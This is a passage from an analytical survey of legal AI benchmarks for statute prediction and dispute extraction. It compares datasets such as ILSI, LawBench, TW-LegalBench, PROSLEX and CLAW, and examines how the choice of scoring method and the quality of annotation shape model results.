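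ILSI has fewer possible answers than CAIL2018 (100 versus 183), but its average test case has 3.78 correct answers, which makes the task harder. The best model in *LeSICiN* had a macro-F1 of 28.45% in 2021, and its performance fell sharply on the less cited sections. Lowering the confidence the model needed to name a section raised macro-recall from 31% to 69% but cut macro-precision from 28% to 12%.

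*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* provides the clearest evidence on the effect of the list. It applied the same methods to ILSI and to Task B of the European dataset, and its trained classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.355 on ILSI and 0.763 on Task B. One likely reason for the difference is that the European task has only ten articles to choose from. The Convention has 66, but the dataset excludes those that applicants rarely invoke and those that do not depend on the facts.

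Another reason is that some sections closely resemble each other. For example, section 341 of the Penal Code punishes wrongful restraint and section 342 punishes wrongful confinement. Using a numerical measure of text similarity, the study found 67 pairs of closely similar sections in ILSI and none among the ten European articles. Sections that closely resembled several others tended to have low scores, as did sections with few training cases.

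Telling similar provisions apart can require legal interpretation. In one ILSI case, the president and secretary of a bank were accused of inserting a false clause in the minutes of a meeting. The gold labels are section 465, which punishes forgery in general, and section 471, which covers using a forged document as genuine. Section 467 also punishes forgery, but only of certain documents, such as wills, valuable securities and receipts for payment. A program that matches on the word "forgery" would probably predict section 467 as well.

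The study also found article numbers left in the facts of both datasets. In the case with the earlier acquittal, for example, the input contains two of the three correct section numbers. The study therefore masked every number in the input before testing its own methods. It could not determine whether the published scores of competing models came from masked text, so some of those scores may be too high.

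### Choosing from a list or recalling from memory

A trained classifier chooses from a fixed list of provisions, but a language model given only the facts must recall that a provision exists and what its number is. Benchmark designers can make recall easier by training the model on labelled cases or putting the text of the provisions in the prompt.

South Korea's LBOX OPEN shows how high scores can go with training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues presented it in 2022 in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Korean Legal Language Understanding and Judgement Prediction*, with two statute tasks built from first-instance judgments. The smaller task has 3,298 examples from 46 common types of case and 188 possible provisions, and the larger has 17,730 examples from 434 types of case and 1,015 provisions. In one example, the answer is Articles 231 and 234 of the Criminal Act, on forging a private document and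 using it. Scoring requires an exact match, so a model that gives only one of those articles gets no credit.

Small language models trained on the first task got 85.7% to 89.4% of the cases exactly right. One of them, LCUBE-base, scored 87.6% on the smaller task and 84.9% on the larger one, a surprisingly small drop given that the larger task has more than five times as many provisions. It also has about six times as many training examples, which probably offset much of the added difficulty. The type of case may help as well, because recognising a case as drunk driving greatly narrows down which article applies. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to difficulty without also knowing the number of training examples and how easily the offence can be identified from the facts.

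LawBench tested language models without this training. Fei and colleagues included three tasks that involve statutes, and they measure quite different abilities:

- In article recitation, the model receives an article number and has to reproduce its text. The articles come from 152 sub-laws under five core laws.
- In fact-based article prediction, the model reads the facts of one of 500 CAIL2018 cases and writes the article numbers.
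- In scene-based article prediction, the model reads a short scenario with a question and writes the relevant provision. ChatGPT wrote the scenarios from the provisions themselves, and the researchers selected 252 of them.

GPT-4, the strongest model overall in that 2023 test, scored 15.38, 52.47 and 27.54 out of 100 on the three tasks with no example in the prompt. The second score is an F1 on provisions a court cited. The other two are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the reference text's wording reappears in the same order. On the scenarios, a model could identify the right provision and still lose points for paraphrasing it. ChatGPT scored far lower than GPT-4 on the court cases (29.50 against 52.47) but higher on the scenarios (31.30), possibly because its wording resembled reference answers it had helped to write.

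The program that reads the model's answers can also affect the score. For the court cases, the LawBench program splits each answer at the Chinese enumeration comma and takes the first number in each piece. This works for a bare list of articles, but if a model wrote "the 1997 Criminal Law, Article 264", the program would apparently record article 1997.

A model given the text of a statute should not need to recall it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the text of one provision at a time and asked whether it applied. To limit the number of questions, the trained classifier first picked the five most probable sections for each Indian case, or the three most probable articles for each European one. GPT-4o mini's best macro-F1 was 0.269 on a sample of 1,000 ILSI cases and 0.625 on Task B, below the classifier's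 score on both.

The test's design limited GPT-4o mini in two ways. The model could not recover a provision that the classifier had left off the shortlist, and ILSI cases have almost four correct sections on average. The prompt also told it to treat a provision as applicable if at least one event or condition in the facts was similar or relevant to one in the provision, which is a much looser standard than a court uses when deciding what to cite. That instruction probably caused many of the extra answers on Task B, where the model had a micro-averaged recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.473.

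LawBench tested models on predicting prison terms, once with only the article's number and once with its full text. When given no example to follow, four of the six models shown in detail did slightly worse with the full text, including GPT-4, which scored 81.91 with it and 82.62 without. The models are all from 2023, and later ones may make better use of the text.

### TW-LegalBench: citing Taiwanese law from memory

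The lowest scores come from Taiwan. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) combines questions from professional examinations with a judgment task based on 14,325 first-instance criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. It includes only judgments with separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning, which excludes many of the short summary judgments that courts use for simple cases. The collection covers more than 700 offence categories. The test uses five cases from each of the 107 categories that have at least ten, for a total of 535, so a rare offence counts as much as a common one such as theft.

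Each model read the facts and wrote the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the court's order. Chen and colleagues did not score the reasoning, because Taiwanese judgments have no standard template for it. To score the provisions, they ran the same search pattern on the court's judgment and the model's answer. The pattern captures all four levels of a Taiwanese provision, from article down to paragraph, subparagraph and item. The models had no list of provisions to choose from and no training on the task.

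Chen and colleagues sorted the citations into three groups: correct, real but inapplicable, and non-existent.

| Model | Release | Matches the court | Real but unmatched | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | April 2024 | 9.9% | 75.0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 5.7% | 70.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 3.9% | 83.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.6% | 81.8% | 15.5% |
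| Breeze 7B | March 2024 | 2.6% | 83.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 2.4% | 80.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 2.0% | 73.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1% | 86.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 0.6% | 83.6% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 0.4% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | December 2025 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 18.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.3% | 89.8% | 9.9% |

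Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the percentages appear to describe the citations the model made. That would make the first column a form of precision. The percentages leave out the provisions that the court cited and the model missed.

The method also doesn't justify the word "inapplicable", because the program only checks whether the court cited the provision. The 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes any provision that fits the facts but the judge had no reason to mention, as well as correct articles with the wrong paragraph.

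The non-existent citations are more worrying, because a provision that isn't in the statute book can't be a defensible alternative. Almost a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's citations were non-existent. Some of these errors may be less serious than they sound, because if the check ran at the same fine level as the matching, a real article with an invented paragraph number would count as non-existent. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate of non-existent citations but tied for the fewest correct ones, so a low rate is little evidence that a model finds the right provisions.

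Llama-Taiwan, a small model trained on Taiwanese text, scored highest. Chen and colleagues attribute its lead to memorisation, since its training data probably included many court judgments, and they warn that such leakage is hard to avoid with public documents. They also conclude that models trained on Taiwanese text cite statutes much more accurately. The table only weakly supports this, because Breeze, the other such model, did no better than GPT-5 and worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

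These low scores probably reflect how predictions are matched to the court's citations as well as the models' ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82.6% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions on criminal law correctly, and about half of its predicted prison terms were within three months of the court's. A model that knew almost nothing about which provisions apply would be unlikely to do both.

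### One fraud case, scored several ways

An invented Taiwanese case shows how much the result depends on how predicted statutes are matched to the ones the court cited. Article 339 of Taiwan's Criminal Code covers ordinary fraud. Article 339-4 sets a heavier penalty for aggravated fraud, and its first paragraph lists the aggravating circumstances. Subparagraph 2 covers fraud by three or more people acting together, and subparagraph 3 covers fraud that uses broadcasting, the internet or similar media to reach the public. The article's second paragraph covers attempts.

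Three people phone a pensioner, pretend to be from her bank and persuade her to transfer her savings. The court convicts them under Article 339-4, paragraph 1, subparagraph 2. It also cites Article 299, paragraph 1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires courts to convict when the evidence proves guilt. The gold label therefore includes both provisions, although the second could appear in almost any conviction.

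The table shows the F1 for seven possible answers. In the last column, the whole set of statutes has to match at the finest level. Numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs and subparagraphs.

| Model's answer | F1 by article | F1 by paragraph | F1 by subparagraph | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 339(1), ordinary fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 339-4(2), attempted aggravated fraud | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | No |
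| 339-4(1)(3), fraud through mass media | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | No |
| 339-4(1)(2), fraud by three or more people | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| Procedure Code 299(1) only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No |
| 339-4(1)(2) and Procedure Code 299(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The same two provisions and 339(1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |

The fourth answer identifies the crime exactly and the fifth contains nothing about it, but they get the same score because each includes one of the two cited provisions and every provision counts equally. A model could raise its average score by adding Article 299 to every answer, regardless of the facts. If the researcher removed procedural provisions from the label, the fourth answer would get a perfect score and the fifth would get zero.

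Finer matching helps separate the second, third and fourth answers, which scoring by article treats as equal. But it gives the third answer the same zero as an answer of ordinary fraud, even though the third has the right offence and penalty and gets only the aggravating circumstance wrong.

The last answer adds ordinary fraud (Article 339). Article 339-4 defines aggravated fraud by reference to Article 339, so a careful lawyer might name both. TW-LegalBench's method would count Article 339 as inapplicable if the court had not cited it. The same method would give the fourth answer 100%, because it does not penalize omissions.

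Article numbers with suffixes could also be misread. Legislators add a suffix when they insert an article between existing ones, and the Chinese text puts the 4 in "339-4" after the word for "article". A search pattern that stops at that word would extract 339 (ordinary fraud) instead of 339-4 (aggravated fraud). If this happened with the judgment and the model wrote "339-4" with a hyphen, the model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

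### Why published scores run from under 10% to above 80%

| Test | Possible answers | Model | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 competition | 183 articles | Winning classifier, trained on the task | Micro-F1 | 95.8% |
| Same test | 183 articles | Same classifier | Macro-F1 | 78.1% |
| LBOX OPEN, smaller task | 188 provisions | Small language models, trained on the task | Exact match | 85.7–89.4% |
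| European Court, Task B | 10 articles | Classifier, trained on the task | Macro-F1 | 76.3% |
| LawBench, court cases | Any article number | GPT-4, untrained on the task | F1 | 52.5% |
| ILSI | 100 sections | Classifier, trained on the task | Macro-F1 | 35.5% |
| TW-LegalBench | Any provision, down to the item | Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained on the task | Share of citations matched | 5.7% |

Training on the task seems to account for much of the range in scores. LawBench took its 500 court cases from CAIL2018, so GPT-4 was tested on the same kind of question as the 2018 competitors. Its F1 score was 52.5%, while a specialised classifier five years older had a micro-F1 of 95.8%. The test cases differ and the two scores may not use the same averaging, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The classifier was trained on about 1.7 million labelled cases and could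 only answer with one of 183 articles.

The European results support the same conclusion. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, a simple statistical classifier based only on word counts had a macro-F1 of 0.701 on Task B after training. It beat GPT-4o mini, which had the text of the articles, and an earlier result for ChatGPT without training (0.553). The classifier probably did better because training on thousands of cases taught it which articles tend to go with which words, which the label rewards, rather than because it understands human rights law better than the language models.

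The choice of measure can change a score almost as much. The neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained scored 97.6% in accuracy but 21.8% in macro-recall on the same articles.

TW-LegalBench combines most of the features that lower a score: no list of answers to choose from, no training, equal weight for rare offences, and matching down to the item. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these contributes. Rescoring the existing answers by article would be an easy way to measure the effect of matching down to the item. ChJGBench also has models write provisions without a list, but only the statute and article number have to match.

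The table mixes models from 2018 to 2025, so it can't serve as a ranking. The newest models in the Taiwanese test date from December 2025 and are older than several in LexPilot, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may remember many more provisions, but it would still lose points under this scoring for naming any applicable provision the judge didn't cite.

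## The statute that governs the facts, as checked by lawyers

The governing provision is the one that decides the legal question in a case, as determined by lawyers or a verified source. When researchers use it as the gold label, a model can get credit for an applicable rule that the judge left out, and gets none for a rule that the judge cited out of routine. But someone with legal training has to identify the governing provision for each item, and lawyers often disagree on which one it is.

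### Rules that courts apply without citing

Suppose the court in the freezer case orders the defendant to pay, and cites rules on product liability, the burden of proof and interest for late payment. Only the product liability rule settles whether the defendant is liable, and the other two are routine. The court might also use the legal definition of a defect without naming the article that contains it, because everyone in the courtroom knows it. Chinese law lets a buyer in this position sue either for breach of contract or in tort, so different provisions could support the same order. The court will normally cite the provision that fits the claim, but a lawyer who knew only the facts could reasonably name a different one.

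Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, studied omitted statute citations in decisions of French first-instance civil courts. Article 1192 of the French Civil Code forbids courts to interpret contract clauses that are already clear. One court stated the same rule without giving the article number, writing that a judge must apply a contract's clear terms when they need no interpretation. A program that copies citations would miss the article.

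The study also measured how well lawyers agree on what a court has applied. Floro and colleagues paired passages from judgments with articles of the code and had OpenAI's o3 model screen the pairs. They kept 1,015 pairs that o3 had judged to be unstated applications of the article. Two members of the team with training in French law labelled every pair independently and agreed on 66.6% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

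$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.666 - 0.500}{1 - 0.500} \approx 0.33$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. One lawyer answered yes for 50% of the pairs and the other for 67%, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree half the time.

These pairs were chosen to be hard. On 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same lawyers agreed 98% of the time. Kappa for that sample would be 0, because one lawyer answered no every time and the other answered no almost every time, so the agreement expected by chance is also 98%. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater chose each answer.

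A third lawyer settled the 339 disputed pairs and answered no for 92.6% of them. In 43.4% of the disputes, the lawyer found that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims. In another 18.0%, special rules applied instead. For example, one court called a copy of a loan agreement a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One lawyer thought the court was applying Article 1361. The other objected that the Consumer Code has its own rules of proof for consumer credit, and the third agreed.

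Models also did worse on the disputed pairs. The best combination of classifiers had an F1 of 0.70. Among pairs with a final label of no, it wrongly predicted yes for 14.3% of the disputed ones and 8.4% of the others.

### How lawyers labelled PROSLEX

For PROSLEX, published in August 2026, Adhikary and colleagues started with 33,546 Indian Supreme Court judgments from 1950 to 2016. About 30% concerned crime. Their legal experts chose seven sections of the Indian Penal Code that were important, distinct and common enough to study: 147 (rioting), 201 (making evidence disappear), 302 (murder), 376 (rape), 420 (cheating), 498A (cruelty to a wife) and 506 (criminal intimidation).

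Two postgraduate legal experts worked on each section. They selected cases in which the court had upheld the section, extracted the facts, and marked each passage that supported applying it. In total, they marked 7,450 passages in 1,623 cases, or about 4.6 per case. The project paid 94 rupees per case, roughly one US dollar, which used up its whole budget.

Selecting only upheld sections fixes a problem with ILSI, whose labels can include an offence of which the court acquitted the accused. But it also means PROSLEX never tests whether a model can reject a charge that looks plausible but fails. Because the experts began with sections the court had applied, they confirmed and explained the court's choice without searching for provisions it had overlooked.

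Adhikary and colleagues compared the two experts' passages using ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording that LawBench also uses. The average score was 0.79 out of 1. To decide which cases needed a further check, they had a senior expert review 50 pairs of annotations. Of the pairs that scored below 0.75, 90% needed correction or a choice between the two versions, so they sent all cases below that score, about 37% of the total, to the senior expert. For the rest, they kept the annotation with the more detailed legal reasoning.

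ROUGE-L measures how much wording two experts' selections share, which can differ from how far they agree about the law. Suppose one expert marks "the accused struck the victim on the head with an axe" and the other marks only "struck the victim on the head". The usual F1 version of ROUGE-L gives 0.71, below the 0.75 threshold, so the pair goes to review although the experts may agree completely. If instead the second expert marks the whole sentence and the words "intending to kill him" just before it, the score is 0.85. That pair skips review, although intention is central to distinguishing murder from a lesser homicide. Adhikary and colleagues don't report how often the two experts assigned the same sections, or how many pairs above 0.75 would have needed correction.

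Other studies of legal annotation use measures that suit the task better. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) used Krippendorff's unitized alpha, which compares where annotators' marked passages start and end, and corrects for chance. The correction matters because two people who each mark most of a page will overlap a lot even if they disagree about the law. On ten cases, agreement was 0.88 for background facts but only 0.57 for legal analysis.

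A more direct check is to have a second lawyer assess the marked passages. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, one expert marks the facts that support finding a human rights violation, and another judges whether those facts support that finding and are enough to establish it. Two lawyers can mark different passages and both pass this test, as long as each set is sufficient.

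Some variation between lawyers is hard to avoid. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) suggests that experts mark different passages partly because they expect different outcomes or already know the case. PROSLEX's experts all knew that the court had upheld the section, which probably made them agree more. Having two annotators and a reviewer is careful by the standards of the field, since *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many legal annotation studies have only one annotator or don't report how much their annotators agreed.

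### PROSLEX scores

Adhikary and colleagues trained five small language models on 70% of the cases and tested them on 20%. InLegalBERT, which had already been trained on Indian legal text, did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.82. LegalBERT scored 0.80, and the three general models scored 0.64 to 0.67.

They also gave four large language models descriptions of the seven sections and tried four ways of prompting. In the first, the models got no examples. In the second, they got a few passages marked by the experts. In the third, they got examples with instructions to reason step by step and explain the answer. In the fourth, called tree of thoughts, a model develops several lines of reasoning at once and drops the less promising ones.

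| Model | No examples | With examples | Step by step, with explanation | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek (70B, distilled) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Some of these averages don't match the scores for individual sections. InLegalBERT's seven section scores average 0.79, not 0.82. The recalculated averages are 0.75 for DeepSeek with examples and 0.73 for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, which reverses their order. On the recalculated figures, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 a lot and Claude slightly but made DeepSeek and Llama worse, although Adhikary and colleagues conclude that large models do best with it.

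The tree-of-thoughts scores are so low that they probably reflect a problem with the procedure. A program that named all seven sections for every case would have a macro-F1 of at least 0.25, judging by the number of test cases for each section. Adhikary and colleagues think the models read the same statutory wording differently in different branches.

Criminal intimidation was the hardest section for nearly every model. InLegalBERT scored 0.45 on it, compared with 0.94 on cheating. Threats often accompany another crime, so they may take up only a sentence or two of the facts.

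### Explanations and their ratings

Legal experts also rated 49 explanations from each large model on a scale from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 4 (fully supports the predicted section). The table compares these ratings to the explanations' ROUGE-L overlap with the passages the annotators had marked.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Explanations rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 3.91 | 47 of 49 |
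| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 3.83 | 46 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | 3.51 | 43 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 3.16 | 38 of 49 |

Llama ranked second on word overlap but last with the experts, mainly because they scored its explanation zero in ten cases, including some where it gave none. Word overlap is therefore a poor substitute for expert review here too.

The high ratings are weaker evidence of legal reasoning than they look. The experts rated whether an explanation fitted the section the model had predicted, so a wrong prediction with a matching explanation could still get a 4. Some published ratings are also strange. One explanation for section 201, on making evidence disappear, got a 4 even though it was about extra compensation under a land acquisition law. An explanation for criminal intimidation got only a 2, though it described a man threatening someone with a revolver to make him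 withdraw a complaint, which seems to fit the offence well.

Comparing a model's supporting sentences with the passages annotators marked can reveal errors that scoring the section number alone would miss. In a case about a disturbance at a hospital, GPT-4 correctly predicted section 147, on rioting, but supported it with a sentence about a scuffle when outsiders arrived. A scuffle alone doesn't amount to rioting. The annotators had marked a different passage, in which the chief medical officer reported that the accused had come with a group of "hooligans", assaulted him and threatened other staff.

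The gold labels can have a similar weakness. Under the Penal Code, rioting requires an unlawful assembly of at least five people. PROSLEX assigns section 147, the rioting provision, to the case of the man killed for blocking a path across his land, but the facts printed by Adhikary and colleagues name only three attackers. The court may have known of others, but a model that applied the definition strictly to those facts would leave out section 147 and lose points.

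### Seven sections of a replaced code

The best score on *LeSICiN*'s ILSI dataset in the earlier comparison was 0.355, compared with a score of 0.82 on PROSLEX, which uses the same code. This difference doesn't show how much the experts' labels helped, because models choose among only seven very different offences on PROSLEX, while ILSI has 100 sections, many of them closely related. Nobody has tested the same models on the same cases with both kinds of label.

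India has since replaced the code. A Ministry of Home Affairs notification (2024) brought nearly all of the new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, into force on 1 July 2024. A comparison table from the Allahabad High Court shows that the punishment for murder moved from section 302 to section 103. Section 302 of the new code covers insulting religious feelings.

The old code still applies to crimes committed before the change, so PROSLEX isn't obsolete. But a model trained on it would give the wrong number for a murder committed today. France also renumbered much of its contract law in 2016, and Floro and colleagues had to match about 150 old article numbers to new ones because courts still apply the old rules to older contracts.

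### Right answers without the governing provision

Governing provisions are easier to obtain for exam questions, because published solutions usually name them. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) uses 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar examinations, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Liao took each answer and its governing provision from two commercial solution manuals and checked the provision against the official database. Each provision had to exist, address the legal issue, and be the rule most directly applicable to the correct option.

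Gemma-4-31B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.6 Flash each answered every question five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention citations, but the models usually cited statutes. Liao checked whether the answer $A$ was correct and whether the response cited the governing provision $G$ at least once. The table shows the four possible combinations for criminal law as percentages of all valid responses. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how often a model cited the governing provision when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

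| Model | Right, cited ($A^+G^+$) | Right, not cited ($A^+G^-$) | Wrong, cited ($A^-G^+$) | Wrong, not cited ($A^-G^-$) | Cited when right | Cited when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 | 34% | 42% |
| Llama | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 65% | 67% |

Between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses gave the right answer without citing the governing provision, and between 15.2% and 21.7% cited it but gave the wrong answer. The last two columns show that in criminal law, citing the provision had almost no relation to getting the answer right, and Gemma cited it more often when its answer was wrong.

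One likely reason is that finding a rule and applying it are separate skills. A question may obviously concern the article on self-defence, but the answer may depend on whether the attack had already ended. A model that names the article but misapplies it can choose the wrong option and still get full marks in statute prediction.

Correct answers that did not cite the governing provision have several possible causes. In civil law, they made up 32.7% to 63.1% of responses. Some cited nothing, which is a smaller fault than citing the wrong rule. But correct answers that cited only other provisions still made up 18.0% to 41.0% of responses across both subjects. In one civil question, governed by Article 1146 on recovering an inheritance, Gemma chose the right option all five times. None of its 15 citations was to Article 1146, and it mostly cited different articles each time.

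Guessing also contributes, since each question has only four options. GPT-4o mini got 37.1% of the civil questions right. If it could reliably answer some questions and picked at random on the rest, it would have answered about 16% reliably and another 21% correctly by chance. More than half of its correct answers could then be luck, and there would be no reason to expect those answers to come with the right provision.

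Liao tested recall of the provisions separately by removing the answer options and asking the models for up to three provisions that governed the facts. Qwen found the governing provision for 42.4% of the civil questions and 45.0% of the criminal ones. The other models found it for 5.1% to 6.8% of the civil questions and 18.5% to 29.2% of the criminal ones. All four models cited the governing provision more often when reasoning about the full question, perhaps because the options contained hints or the models could cite more than three provisions. Among the civil questions Qwen answered correctly, it failed to cite the governing provision in 23.3% of those where it had found the provision in the separate test, and in 64.1% of those where it had not.

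In another test, Liao added one sentence to the civil law prompt, telling the models they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number.

| Share of responses | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing an article, original prompt | 70.7% | 79.5% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Citing an article, with the added sentence | 5.3% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct, original prompt | 71.3% | 42.5% | 37.1% | 74.7% |
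| Correct, with the added sentence | 71.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 72.4% |

Citations from the first three models nearly disappeared, but accuracy barely changed, which suggests that these models didn't need to write the article numbers to choose an answer. They may still have reasoned from the rules, since 85.7% of their responses without an article number referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". A lawyer may also remember a rule but not its number. An unrequested citation from these models is therefore weak evidence that they know the provision, and a simple instruction can remove many unreliable citations.

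Liao acknowledges that multiple-choice questions let models eliminate options without finding the rule, so the mismatch may be smaller in open-ended work. The four models were chosen to represent common uses and did not include the strongest available, so these rates may not apply to frontier models. Because the scoring accepts only one provision, it can mark a legally sound alternative as a miss, as with the buyer who can sue in contract or in tort. But it is lenient toward responses that list several irrelevant provisions, which still count as hits if they include the governing one.

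### Remembering the exact text and number

A model may understand a rule but fail these tests because it can't recall the rule's number. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this recall directly. The researchers collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions and divided them into 64,849 entries, down to the subparagraph. In one task, the model received an entry's text and the version of the statute, and had to give the entry's number. In the other, it received the number and had to recite the text.

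Doubao-1.5-Pro did best of the ten models, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.1% and 55.8%, and the next model, Qwen-2.5-Max, scored only 24.1%. Average accuracy across the ten models fell by about two thirds when they also had to name the right paragraph. This supports the suspicion that the match rate in TW-LegalBench is very low partly because it requires matches below the article level.

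Doubao was also best at reciting text, but its ROUGE-L score was only 0.555. GPT-4o's output had almost no exact overlap with the official text. It scored 0.018 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, while Doubao scored 0.451. The gap was much smaller on a measure of similarity in meaning (0.592 against 0.808), so GPT-4o seems to have reproduced the gist of many provisions. But a paraphrase can change a legal condition or penalty. DeepSeek-R1, for example, recited Article 45 of the Advertising Law correctly and then added penalties from Article 64. When asked for an article on foreigners with permanent residence, it produced a nonexistent rule about people stranded in China by equipment failure.

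To see whether this knowledge matters for legal analysis, Xu and colleagues gave the models the facts and outcomes of 254 guiding cases from the Supreme People's Court and had them answer the central disputed question in each. A language model graded the answers out of 100, using the court's reasoning as a reference. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest with 84.8. Doubao, the best at recall, came seventh with 71.5.

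Across the ten models, these scores had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on article numbers and 0.70 with accuracy on paragraphs. Xu and colleagues conclude that good legal reasoning needs both accurate knowledge and general reasoning ability. That is plausible, but ten models are too few to measure the relationship well, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.61 runs from about zero to 0.9. Stronger models may also simply do better on both tasks.

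A model that can look up a statute shouldn't need to remember it, but it still has to find the right version. Xu and colleagues give two examples of failures by chatbots with web search. Doubao, asked for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of June 2017, returned the 1989 text of Article 11, which had since become Article 12. DeepSeek-R1, asked for an article of the Securities Law as of August 2014, found a page from 1998, identified the date, and still used the text because other pages seemed to confirm it. That provision had moved from Article 82 to Article 89 in 2005. These are single examples from models of early 2025, so they don't show how often current systems make such mistakes. But they illustrate why a benchmark has to specify the date of the law as well as the article number. Otherwise, it will mark an answer that is correct under one version as wrong under another.

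## Disputed issues: categories, written summaries and how they are matched

Unlike a provision, a disputed issue has no official name or number. Someone has to decide what the issues in a case are, how to write them down, and whether two descriptions refer to the same issue. All three decisions affect a model's score on dispute extraction.

### What counts as a disputed issue

In the freezer case, one disputed issue is whether the defect caused the claimant's loss, because the parties disagree about it and the court must settle it. Disputed issues are easy to confuse with other parts of a case:

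- A claim is what the claimant asks for, in this case compensation.
- A fact is something that happened, such as the compressor failing after a month. It becomes a disputed issue only if the parties disagree about it and the result depends on it.
- A cause of action, such as product liability, covers thousands of cases, which can turn on completely different points.

Dispute extraction also differs from the issue-spotting that law schools test in exams. LegalBench, a large American benchmark, includes a version of that task. An exam question describes a series of events, and the student lists every legal problem they raise. If the freezer's warranty broke a consumer protection rule, a good student would mention it, but in court it is a disputed issue only if one party relies on it and the other objects.

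Researchers define disputed issues in slightly different ways. Xie and colleagues describe them as points of dispute that arise from the parties' claims and that the court must resolve. Xu and colleagues define the focus of dispute as the central questions the court deliberated. The two definitions cover the same issues in most cases but can differ in harder ones.

Suppose the freezer's seller argues that the freezer was not defective and that the buyer sued too late. If the court dismisses the claim as late, it never has to decide whether the freezer was defective. Whether the freezer was defective counts as a disputed issue if issues are defined by the parties' arguments, but not if they are defined by the court's deliberations. A lawyer preparing the case would list both points, because nobody knows beforehand which one the court will use.

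Conversely, a court can decide a case on a point the parties never disagreed about. For example, two parties argue about whether a loan has been repaid, and the judge decides without being asked that the loan contract is void. If disputed issues are defined by what the parties disagree about, the contract's validity isn't one. A label copied from the court's reasoning would probably include it anyway, and a model given only the parties' statements would have little chance of finding it.

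A third difficulty is deciding where one issue ends and the next begins. "Is the defendant liable, and for how much?" could be one issue or two. LEGIT, the Korean dataset, arranges issues in a tree, but most benchmarks use a flat list, which requires choosing a level of detail. The number of issues per case therefore depends on who writes the list. In FocalLaw, the dataset of 1,000 Chinese civil cases, the judge and the parties settled which issues were in dispute before the court debate. *To Judge or Not to Judge* reports an average of 1.96 issues per case and a maximum of four. The experts who labelled LexIssue found an average of 3.03 and a maximum of seven. The two datasets cover different types of case, but lawyers asked to list every issue probably also divide them more finely than a judge organising a hearing.

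FocalLaw's issues have the advantage that the people who wrote them did not yet know the outcome.

### Choosing from fixed categories

The older test of dispute extraction avoids these problems by giving the model a list of categories. In LawBench's version, the model reads the claimant's and defendant's statements and chooses from 16 categories, such as contract validity, interest, division of property and the limitation period (the time limit for suing). Fei and colleagues took the cases from LAIC2021, a Chinese legal AI competition.

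In the printed example, a father says that his son tricked him into signing a contract to sell his home and never paid. The son says that his father signed voluntarily and that he paid in full. The gold label is "contract effectiveness", or whether the contract is valid. The label is correct, but it would also fit a case about a forged signature or a buyer who was too young to sign. It doesn't show that this case depends on whether the son deceived his father. It also leaves out the payment dispute, because the prompt limits each item to one category.

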